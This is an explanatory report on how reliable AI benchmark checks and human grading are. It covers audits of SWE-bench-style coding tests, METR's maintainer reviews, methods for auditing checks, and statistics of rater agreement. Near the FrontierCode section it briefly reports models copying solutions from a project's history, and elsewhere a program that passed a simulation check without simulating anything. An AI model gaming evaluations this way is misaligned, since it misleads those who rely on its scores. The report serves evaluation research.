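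OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer and more realistic tasks. Later in 2026 it also audited the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, and it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This time models did much of the checking. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts, and flagged suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In parallel, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

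| Reviewer | Tasks reviewed | Tasks judged faulty | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic filter | 731 | 286 (flagged as suspicious) | 39.1% |
| AI agents, then a researcher | 286 | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five engineers per task | 286 | 249 | 34.1% |

Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. That estimate could be low, because neither review looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. The two reviews also weren't fully independent, since the engineers could consult the models' analysis after forming their own view. The reviews differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Perhaps a missing test is harder for an agent to notice because it produces no failure to investigate.

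Some of the faults are very small. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that specified a single space when the hidden test required two.

### Passes that do not hold up

Researchers have mostly written more tests to find bad work that had passed. On SWE-bench Verified, *UTBoost* (2025) identified 169 faulty patches (sets of code changes) that the original tests had accepted. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

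Tests written in advance catch only the mistakes that somebody anticipated. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead had an AI agent look for weak points in each passing patch. The agent lists the requirements in the task description, notes which ones the official tests miss, and writes a new test wherever it suspects the patch falls short. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent, judging from the description alone, must then agree that the task required the behaviour. Every overturned pass comes with a test that anyone can rerun.

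| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |
| All five | 4,487 | 34.4% |

The attempts came from versions of Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini released in 2026. Most of the attempts were on DeepSWE, so the overall 34.4% mainly reflects that benchmark.

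The errors in the overturned patches differ a good deal in seriousness. One patch cut the end off its compressed data to make it shorter than another file. The data would no longer decompress, but the official test compared only the lengths. Another patch let programmers assign values to part of a list, but worked incorrectly when they assigned a list to a reversed copy of itself. Many users would never encounter that case, though the description covered it.

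This helps to explain why two assessments of DeepSWE's tests disagree. Its developer, Datacurve, had a language model judge whether patches solved the problem on 30 tasks each from DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted incorrect patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's. Yao and colleagues overturned 43.5% of DeepSWE's passes, but their agents looked for any unmet requirement and could run code to prove it.

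The 0.3% is probably too low. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) removed one block of changes at a time from DeepSWE's reference solutions. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of the incomplete versions still received full marks. But 43.5% may be too high for anyone who only needs the feature to work in ordinary use, and the figure also depends on how one reads the task. In a simpler version of their audit, Yao and colleagues ran the tests that had exposed faults in a few patches on every other patch for the same task. This overturned 64% of DeepSWE's passes, but the full audit confirmed only about half of those verdicts, mainly because the task descriptions were ambiguous.

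Stricter tests need checking as much as the ones they replace. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that had earned a training reward from a weak set of tests but failed a stricter one. An early version of the audit classed 69% of them as actually incorrect, but the share fell to 48% as the auditors refined their rules. In the other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs or assumed an unstated convention, or the program hit a time or memory limit.

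### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Even flawless tests would not show whether code is readable or fits the project. To measure what tests miss, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review AI-written code. In its March 2026 study, four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests on 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The pull requests came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

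The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would a real contribution. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. They were not told whether a person or a model had written it, but the blinding was imperfect because AI code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember a human patch. METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests, because the maintainers' usual testing tools would not run on such old versions of the code.

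METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. This doesn't mean that a third of the human patches were bad. The maintainers rated around 85% of them as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptance, so much of the disagreement was over finishing touches. METR therefore treats 68% as the score that good human work would get from these reviewers, and divides each model's acceptance rate by it:

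adjusted rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

If maintainers would accept a model's patch on 34% of the tasks, the model's adjusted rate is 34 / 68 = 50%. The test scores don't need this adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied a maintainer on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

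The adjustment assumes that maintainers judge AI patches as strictly as human ones. It also depends on just 47 patches. By a rough calculation, sampling error alone means the true baseline could be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap is large at either end of that range, but it varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

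The maintainers' reasons show that the tests missed two kinds of fault. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which are matters of judgement that the tests didn't cover. Others broke other code or didn't fix the bug, which tests should catch. The mix of faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to fix the problem. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

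To look for the opposite error, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only 1 of the 27 issues involved. OpenAI found that most of its 138 tasks were unfair, but the two audits counted different things. OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed and counted those whose tests could reject a correct fix. METR counted patches that a maintainer would have accepted, and a patch that fails an unfair test may also have other faults. METR's 31 patches were not a random sample, so they are weak evidence that unfair rejections are rare.

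METR does not take its result as a limit on what the models could do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review, and METR thinks better prompting would probably remove many of the faults. The study also covered no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025. The acceptance rate appeared to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR kept only the models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

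In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* had reported a similar result from a smaller study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that repairing a passing patch would take 26 minutes on average, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers had needed per task. If that rough estimate is right, a patch that fails review can still save most of the work.

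Code can check some of what maintainers want. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, with criteria that maintainers wrote for their own projects. The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. They must fail there, because tests that pass could not have detected the bug. Other checks limit which files and how many lines a patch may change. A language model grades readability and style.

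The maintainers also decide which criteria are "blockers", and a patch that misses any of them scores zero. One task required all warnings to be printed through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the patch failed because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. The decision was reasonable, but another maintainer might have accepted the patch.

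A correct patch can also be poor evidence of skill. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026 after finding that some models had copied solutions from a project's history. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that FrontierCode now scores a run as zero if the model consults a source containing the solution.

### How to audit a check

A check's author can find many faults before any model attempts the task, by trying the check on work of known quality. In the *Veritas* study, Zhang and colleagues used four kinds of trial solution. For the bug fix, they might look like this:

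| Trial solution | Example | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The engineer's own fix | Pass |
| Nothing | The original code, unchanged | Fail |
| Near miss | A fix that blocks an empty password but not a missing one | Fail |
| Harmless variant | The same fix with a differently worded error message | Pass |

On τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the official checks classified every trial solution correctly for 89 of 146 tasks. For 33 others, they accepted at least one solution that was almost right but still wrong. The remaining 24 tasks required leaving the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison.

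Whether checks are more often too lenient or too strict varies by benchmark, so an author can't fix them by loosening or tightening them all. Among the suspected faults that survived review in another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, 91 made a check too lenient and 29 made one too strict. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in its own checks, 24 of which caused good work to be rejected. One of the two that let bad work pass gave full marks for a fluid simulation to a 134-line program that evaluated formulas printed in the task instead of simulating anything.

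Testing checks on harmless variants matters most when a model writes the checks. On one benchmark of command-line tasks, the checks that the *Veritas* system generated accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that some checks rejected correct solutions because models had tested them only on the kinds of solutions they already allowed. Formal proof needs a similar safeguard, because a specification can be impossible to satisfy. *Vero* (2026) lets an agent submit a machine-checked proof that no program could meet the specification.

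Trial solutions cover only the mistakes that their author thinks of. Once real submissions exist, an audit should go on to these steps:

1. State what a pass should mean. "The bug is gone" and "a maintainer would accept this" are different standards, and experts should answer them separately.
2. Draw random samples from the passes and from the failures. OpenAI's first audit started from tasks that a model often failed, and METR's looked almost entirely at patches that had passed, so neither could measure both errors well.
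3. Hide the check's verdict and the author of each submission, and mix in human work that experts have already accepted.
4. Have at least two experts grade each submission independently, and ask for the reason behind every rejection.
5. Investigate each disagreement with the check. For a suspected false accept, write a test that the reference solution passes and the submission fails. For a suspected false reject, find the line in the check that demands something the task did not.
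6. Count false accepts and false rejects separately, and scale each count up to the full set.

Suppose a check passes 600 of 1,000 submissions. Experts grade 100 of the passes and find 15 bad ones, then grade 100 of the failures and find 10 good ones. Across all 1,000 submissions, those rates imply about 90 false accepts and 40 false rejects, before allowing for sampling error. The true number of good submissions is about 600 − 90 + 40 = 550. The pass rate is only about five points too high because the errors partly cancel, but the check has given the wrong verdict on about 130 submissions.

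## Collecting human judgements

An audit like this is only as reliable as the experts' grades, which depend on who the experts are, how the question is put to them and how much time they have. Whoever runs the audit has to decide these things before grading starts.

### Who should grade

*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises choosing raters by what they must know to apply the criterion. An engineer should decide whether the note on the bug fix makes the cause clear, while customers are better judges of whether they find a chatbot's apology sincere. Lay raters cost less than experts and are easier to find in large numbers, but they need more supervision. Even experts disagree with one another, but the review argues that their disagreement is often more informative than agreement among people who can't see the relevant distinctions.

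### Scores, comparisons and separate criteria

A rater can give each output an absolute score, say from 1 to 5, or look at two outputs and choose the better one. Absolute scores show how good the work is and allow comparisons between outputs scored by different raters. But one rater's 3 may be another's 4, and a rater's own standard can change. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging eight entries from an AI safety competition, seven of them in one long evening. A script that Schipper used as a check showed that the standard had dropped by three quarters of a level along the way.

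Pairwise comparison avoids much of this problem, because a tired or lenient rater is about equally tired or lenient towards both outputs. Many people also find it easier to say which of two notes is clearer than to say how clear each one is. But the winner may still be bad, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly. Twenty outputs make 190 pairs, although a ranking doesn't need all of them. If the question is whether to use the work, as when a maintainer accepts a patch or sends it back, a yes or no may be the most useful format, but it doesn't distinguish work that nearly passes from work that fails badly.

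Raters can give one overall verdict or judge each criterion separately. Separate verdicts show a developer what to fix. They also leave less room for disagreement, because two engineers who differ over whether a note is "good" may well agree that it names the faulty line and omits how the agent tested the fix. But a list of criteria can miss something important, and somebody has to decide how much each item counts. A rater giving an overall verdict can consider faults that nobody anticipated. METR's maintainers partly combined the two methods by giving one verdict and a main reason for it.

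### Turning pairwise choices into a ranking

The usual way to turn pairwise choices into a ranking is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each model a strength, which is a positive number, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

where a and b are the two strengths. Suppose raters compare the two models' answers 100 times and prefer A's answer 75 times. The best-fitting strengths are those that make a / (a + b) equal 0.75, so A is three times as strong as B. Only the ratio matters, so B can have a strength of 1 and A a strength of 3.

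With two models, the formula only restates the votes, but with a third it can predict the results of comparisons nobody has made. If raters prefer B to model C two times out of three, B is twice as strong as C, which makes A six times as strong as C. The formula then predicts that raters would prefer A to C in 6 / (6 + 1) = 86% of comparisons. With dozens of models, a computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

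Leaderboards usually show these strengths on the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, where a tenfold ratio equals 400 points. A's threefold advantage is therefore worth 400 × log₁₀ 3 = 191 points. But with only a hundred votes, sampling error means that A's true share could be anywhere from about 67% to 83%, a lead of roughly 120 to 280 points.

The formula also assumes that quality lies on a single scale. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because each model is better at different subjects, no set of strengths can reproduce their choices, and the ranking will not show this cycle.

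A ranking from pairwise choices still has to be compared with something else to show whether it reflects good judgement. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) had a language model choose between the core ideas of 38 papers on reinforcement learning and turned its choices into an Elo ranking. It then tested the model's taste by measuring how well this ranking matched the rate at which the papers had gathered citations in their first 15 months. Citations are easy to count, but papers also get more of them when the topic is fashionable or the authors are well known.

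Public preference leaderboards collect votes from anyone who visits. The best known began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. With enough votes, the site can measure precisely which model's answers its visitors prefer on the requests they happen to type. Those visitors may not resemble a company's customers or a hospital's doctors. Many probably don't check the facts or run the code before voting, so a confident wrong answer can win.

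*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* notes that users' satisfaction can be a valid measure of perceived helpfulness without being a valid measure of accuracy. Raters may also consistently prefer longer answers even when length is unrelated to correctness, and collecting more votes only measures that preference more precisely. The model strengths estimated from votes are relative, so the top-ranked model could still be too unreliable for a particular job.

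### Blinding, time and practice

Hiding the source of each output matters as much here as in an audit, because knowing it can sway raters. Shuffling the outputs and hiding other grades, including a model grader's, also helps, since a rater who has seen those grades no longer provides independent evidence. Including good human work among the outputs, like METR's human patches, shows how strict the raters are.

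The time raters have limits which faults they can find. The GDPval experts took over an hour per comparison, and with five minutes they would have had to judge largely by appearance. Tools matter too, because an engineer who can run the bug fix will notice problems that can't be seen by reading it. When people are compared with a model grader, both need the same evidence and similar tools. Otherwise a difference in their scores may only reflect a difference in resources. Long sessions tire people, so raters who get more time for each output should judge fewer outputs per session.

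A practice round can reveal whether raters understand the instructions in the same way. Everyone grades the same dozen outputs alone, then compares grades. If half of the raters failed a note because it didn't mention testing, the instructions need to specify whether a note must mention it. The practice grades shouldn't count towards the results. With too much training, raters may absorb the designer's idea of a clear note, and they will then agree more with one another but perhaps less with the engineers who will read the notes.

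### How many raters, and when they should talk

A second and third opinion can correct one rater's mistakes. Suppose each rater is right 85% of the time about whether the note matches the code, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939

The majority is therefore right 94% of the time, and the error rate falls from 15% to 6%. With five raters, the majority would be right 97% of the time. In a group of three, the third rater only needs to grade a note when the first two disagree, because otherwise the third can't change the outcome. With these numbers, the first two agree on about three quarters of the notes, so this method gives exactly the same verdicts with about 2.3 gradings per note instead of 3.

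Shared errors reduce the gain. Suppose 10% of the notes contain a plausible false claim that fools every rater, while the raters' other mistakes are still independent. A rater who is right on 94.4% of the remaining notes is still right 85% of the time overall. The majority of three is then right on 99.1% of the remaining notes and none of the deceptive ones, or 89% overall (0.9 × 99.1%). Adding more raters could not raise this above 90%. People tend to share errors when they have the same background, follow the same misleading instructions or lack the time to check the same detail, so varying the panel can help more than enlarging it.

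Taking a majority vote can lower accuracy. If a question misleads lay raters so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time.

Errors can also spread through conversation, so raters should grade alone before they discuss anything. Otherwise the most confident rater may decide the grade for everyone. Discussion afterwards still helps, because a rater who overlooked a sentence can correct the mistake.

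Some disagreements will remain. For each one, the organisers can record both views, drop the case or ask a senior expert to adjudicate. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends strict adjudication for safety-critical facts, such as whether a patient must avoid a certain drug, and keeping the range of opinion on subjective questions. Dropping disputed cases is the easiest option, but it changes what the remaining cases measure.

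### TASTE, a careful collection

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, applied many of these precautions to the very difficult judgement of which of two AI safety research proposals is better. They wanted to know whether models could help choose research directions, which would matter if AI systems did much of the research themselves.

The team began with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a fellowship programme. For each proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions that might have prompted it. One was how to anticipate attacks that the designers of a safety test had never thought of. The team added its own questions and discarded any that were vague or gave away the original idea. Opus 4.6 then drafted 80 new proposals per question. Several rounds of selection, mostly by models, left 135 proposals, three for each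 of 45 questions.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety graded the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. Working alone, each researcher scored the three proposals from 1 to 5 on their aims, their approach and their overall quality. An overall score of 1 meant a proposal like a typical language model's, and 5 meant one like a full-time safety researcher's. The researchers also ranked the three proposals and stated whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their own grades. The two pairs didn't discuss the proposals with each other, so each could serve as a check on the other.

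The researchers had 90 minutes to grade five questions alone and another 60 to discuss them. That is about six minutes of individual grading per proposal, which seems short for a project that might take someone four months. The whole collection took about 90 hours of researchers' time. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* asked about web search and thought the researchers' resources were too limited for them to form a considered opinion.

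Agreement was poor at first. The table gives the share of comparisons in which a researcher preferred the same proposal as a researcher from the opposite pair:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not improve agreement overall. Only the confident judgements made after discussion, which covered 65 of the 353 comparisons, were clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. The rise from 59% to 68% involves so few comparisons that it could be luck, so the evidence for combining discussion with the confidence filter is stronger than the evidence for discussion alone.

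Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and had a language model sort the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. A colleague can correct those mistakes, but talking may not settle the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations about what would work, or the 21% that came from different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count.

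For the benchmark, the team kept a pair of proposals only if the same researcher had scored both, felt strongly confident about both after discussion, and put them at least two points apart overall. That researcher's preference became the reference label. The two proposals could come from the same question or from different ones. The team also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that passed the other filters. This left 92 pairs.

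None of these filters used the opinions of the opposite pair of researchers, so the team could use those opinions to estimate how well people would do on the benchmark. If the team had kept only the proposal pairs on which everyone agreed, the human score would have been 100% by construction. For each proposal, the team randomly picked one of the two overall scores from the opposite pair of researchers, then checked whether the label favoured the proposal with the higher score. It did 77% of the time, over the 85 proposal pairs where this check was possible.

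The two scores often came from different people with different habits, so 77% is probably a slight underestimate. A stricter method, counting only pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, choosing the favoured proposal 60% of the time, and the lowest score was about 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance and none of the others clearly was.

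A score below 50% may be chance on a small test, but a model can also consistently favour something that researchers don't. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that came from different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, which each came from the same question. The instructions told both researchers and models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' explanations suggest that they often judged by this anyway. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

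### What the filtering costs

TASTE's 92 pairs have cleaner labels but include only 50 of the 135 proposals. Each question had three proposals, which allowed 135 comparisons in total between answers to the same question, but the benchmark includes only 18 of them. A research manager choosing between several plans for the same problem needs this kind of comparison.

The two-point rule also removes close decisions. For confident judgements about proposals from the same question, it raised agreement from 68% to 83% but reduced the number of pairs from 58 to 18. A model that matched the researchers on TASTE would show that it can recognise a difference that seems large to a confident expert, but it might still be useless for choosing between two promising plans. The confidence filter probably also favours topics that these ten researchers knew well. Every proposal came from the same model, so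 the results may not carry over to human proposals.

For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used existing review scores instead of recruiting a new panel of experts. They reconstructed 1,099 research proposals, 22 times as many as TASTE uses, from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They then labelled each proposal with the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers had given the paper. But the reviewers had been scoring papers with finished results, and a sensible plan can become a badly executed paper.

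Filtering is still reasonable when the unfiltered labels are close to random. Evaluators who filter should keep the discarded cases and report separately how people and models perform on them, so that readers can see how much of the original question the score covers.

### When experts grade the work itself

TASTE tests whether models can judge research plans. People can also judge open-ended work that models have done, as METR's staff did in November 2026.

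*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included several tasks that code can't easily score. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff graded the designs. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

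*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) quotes METR's verdict that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Faisal also writes that no design was good enough for METR to use, which is hard to reconcile with that verdict. METR's more favourable wording, which describes a model that has just about reached the standard, is the better guide because METR did the grading.

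Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had been using such tasks for some months. It gave Claude Mythos 5.1 an open-ended research assignment called Sunlight, which ends in a written report (METR, 2026), and it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a set of conceptual arguments that people had already rated. There are still too few tasks of this kind to reliably predict how quickly models will improve at them.

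Other organisations could also draw tasks from their own work and grade the results by hand against the standard they expect of their employees. Each organisation's grades would reflect its own standard, and another employer might rank the same work differently.

For research, the organisers could give agents a question that somebody has already studied but not yet published on, and ask that researcher to judge the results. Someone who has spent months on a question is well placed to notice when working code doesn't support the conclusion. But they have already settled on one approach and may judge others too harshly. The organisers could therefore pair each researcher with an independent expert, and mix the agents' reports with human ones without telling the graders which are which.

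## How far human judgement can serve as the standard

The researchers who graded proposals for TASTE followed careful rules, but across all their comparisons, two researchers who had not conferred chose the same proposal only about half the time. Agreement reached 77% on the finished benchmark because the team had kept only confident, clear-cut preferences. Anyone who wants to use such grades as reference labels has to know why raters disagree. Sometimes a rater was careless, or the instruction was ambiguous and each rater followed a different meaning. But two careful raters can also read the instruction the same way and still hold different views about what is good. Organisers should remove carelessness and ambiguity as far as they can, but if they train raters out of a real difference of view, the labels will only overstate how certain people are.

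### Telling the causes apart

The note on the bug fix can produce all of these disagreements. An engineer who skims past the sentence about the cause will fail a clear note by mistake. Two engineers who both read it closely may disagree because the instruction didn't specify a reader, so one asks whether a teammate would understand the note and the other asks whether a newcomer would. Even after they agree on a reader, one may think a single accurate sentence is enough while the other wants the whole chain of events.

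*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper, distinguishes *ambiguous* instructions, which give too little context to infer what their author meant, from *vague* ones, which rely on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". An author can quickly fix an ambiguous instruction, for example by saying who the reader is. A vague concept may have no settled meaning even for the author, and any sharper definition then favours some people's understanding of it over others'.

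Each cause leaves different traces in the data:

| Cause | The same rater grades the note again | Where disagreements fall | Effect of a clearer instruction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Verdict often changes | Scattered, perhaps more of them late in a session | Small | Shorter sessions, more raters |
| Ambiguous instruction | Verdict usually stays | On particular criteria or kinds of note | Large | Rewrite the instruction |
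| Difference of view | Verdict usually stays | On borderline notes, often between the same people | Small | Record the range of verdicts |

Repeated notes give a rough measure of carelessness, provided that enough time passes for raters to forget their first verdict. Say two engineers disagree on 25% of notes, and each reverses their own verdict on 8% of the repeats. Lapses of that frequency would make even two like-minded engineers disagree on about 8% of notes. If *d* is the share of notes on which their considered views differ, then

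0.92 × d + 0.08 × (1 − d) = 0.25

which makes *d* about 20%. If a clearer instruction then brings the disagreement down from 25% to 15%, the same equation puts *d* at about 8%. The old wording was therefore responsible for roughly 12 of the 20 points. The remaining 8% are differences of view, or ambiguities that nobody has noticed yet. The calculation assumes that lapses are independent and equally common on every note. In practice people probably reverse themselves more often on borderline notes, so the result is only a guide.

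A new instruction can also end a disagreement by replacing the question with a different one. For example, a $10,000 threshold would replace the question of whether a conflict of interest is "material" with whether it exceeds that amount. Similarly, if engineers judging whether notes are clear are told to pass every note that names the faulty line, the developer should report how many notes name the line, not how many are clear.

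When people really do hold different views, a grader can try to reproduce the difference. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends comparing the spread of a model's verdicts with the spread of human verdicts. If six people in ten find a joke offensive, a grader that puts the chance of offence at 60% describes them better than one that puts it at 100%, although both match the majority verdict. The review also suggests making the comparison separately for different groups of raters, because a grader can match the overall spread and still be far from the views of one group.

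### When several verdicts are defensible

Most rating forms require a single answer, so a rater who thinks a chatbot's reply could fairly count as either rude or merely blunt has to pick one, and the form does not record the doubt. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues (2025) use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where a criterion allows more than one valid reading, so that a rater may consider several verdicts correct. They treat the effect of the forced choice as a separate source of variation, alongside lapses of attention and real differences of interpretation.

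The harm comes from the fact that people and models may have different habits when they have to choose. Imagine 100 replies, of which 60 are plainly polite or plainly rude and 40 are borderline. The raters, made to choose, give every borderline reply the benefit of the doubt. Two model graders then judge the same replies:

| | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 plain cases | 60 | 48 |
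| Verdict on the 40 borderline replies | Rude | Not rude |
| Agreement with the raters' forced choices | 60% | 88% |
| Verdicts that the raters consider defensible | 100% | 88% |

A developer who looks only at agreement with the forced choices will pick the lenient grader, even though it gets a fifth of the plain cases wrong. The strict grader scores far worse on agreement but makes no indefensible decisions.

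Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for a *response set*, every verdict they consider reasonable, and testing graders against those sets. They compared this method with the usual one on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial models. Graders chosen in the usual way performed up to 31% worse than graders chosen with response sets. The typical gap was smaller, but a developer cannot tell how large it is on a new task without collecting some response sets.

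One drawback of the method is that a reply can't count against any grader if both verdicts on a yes-or-no criterion are defensible, so only 60 of the 100 replies in the example test the graders. Raters can also tick both boxes to avoid making a decision. The number of items with more than one acceptable verdict is therefore worth reporting. Anyone deciding whether to block a borderline reply also still needs a policy, such as blocking it if at least a third of raters would accept "rude".

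### What agreement can hide

Even where only one verdict is right, the usual statistics can give a strange picture. Take two raters who each fail 5 of 100 outputs, but never the same ones. They agree on the 90 outputs that both pass, so their agreement is 90%. Two raters with those pass rates would agree by chance on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of outputs, which makes Cohen's kappa

κ = (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05

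The raters therefore do slightly worse than chance, in spite of their 90%. If failures were common, the same number of disagreements would give a completely different kappa:

| | Failures are rare | Failures are common |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters pass | 90 | 45 |
| Only the first rater fails | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater fails | 5 | 5 |
| Both raters fail | 0 | 45 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
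| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |

Both statistics are correct, but a reader needs the four counts to interpret them. In the left-hand column, the raters agree only that most outputs are fine. If the goal is to find bad outputs, the useful result is that ten outputs received a fail from at least one rater and none received a fail from both.

The raters may still be useful. Each of the ten outputs could contain a real fault that only one rater noticed, in which case both raters are right about the faults they flag but miss others, and they are more valuable together than apart. Or all ten could be false alarms. The table would be the same in either case, so the only way to tell is to examine the ten outputs.

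This is the more general trouble with agreement: it is not accuracy. The two are connected only under some strong assumptions. If every case has a right answer, two raters are equally accurate, and their errors are independent, then they agree when both are right or, on a two-way choice, when both are wrong. With *p* for the chance that a rater is right, an agreement of 77%, the human figure for TASTE's filtered benchmark, gives

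p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77

and *p* comes out at 0.87. Each rater is right about 87% of the time. A perfect grader, which is never wrong, would agree with either of them 87% of the time, because it would differ from a rater exactly where that rater had made a mistake.

On these assumptions, a model grader can agree with a human rater more often than two raters agree with each other, so agreement between humans is not the ceiling that developers often describe. A grader that agrees with a rater 77% of the time is about as accurate as another rater. A better grader would score higher, up to 87% for a perfect one. A score above 87% means that the grader has begun to reproduce the rater's mistakes. Better labels raise this limit, and a perfect grader would agree with the majority verdict of three such raters about 95% of the time.

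The assumption most likely to fail is that the grader's errors are independent of the rater's. Without it, the same agreement rate can correspond to very different accuracies. Suppose a rater is right on 87 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a grader agrees with the rater on 85. If the grader avoids all 13 of the rater's mistakes, it disagrees with the rater on those 13 and on two others, where it is wrong, so it is right on 98. If it repeats all 13 mistakes, its 15 disagreements with the rater are also errors, so it is right on only 72. For research taste, two good proposals may have no right order, and then the 87% figure has no meaning.

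### Mistakes that raters share

Much therefore depends on whether raters make the same mistakes, and there is evidence that they do. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues produced answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and asked people to mark errors in them and rate them overall. The overall ratings reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistencies. People also preferred the more assertive answers. Assertiveness distorted the error marking too, which is worse, because a developer might otherwise have avoided the problem by asking about errors instead of preferences.

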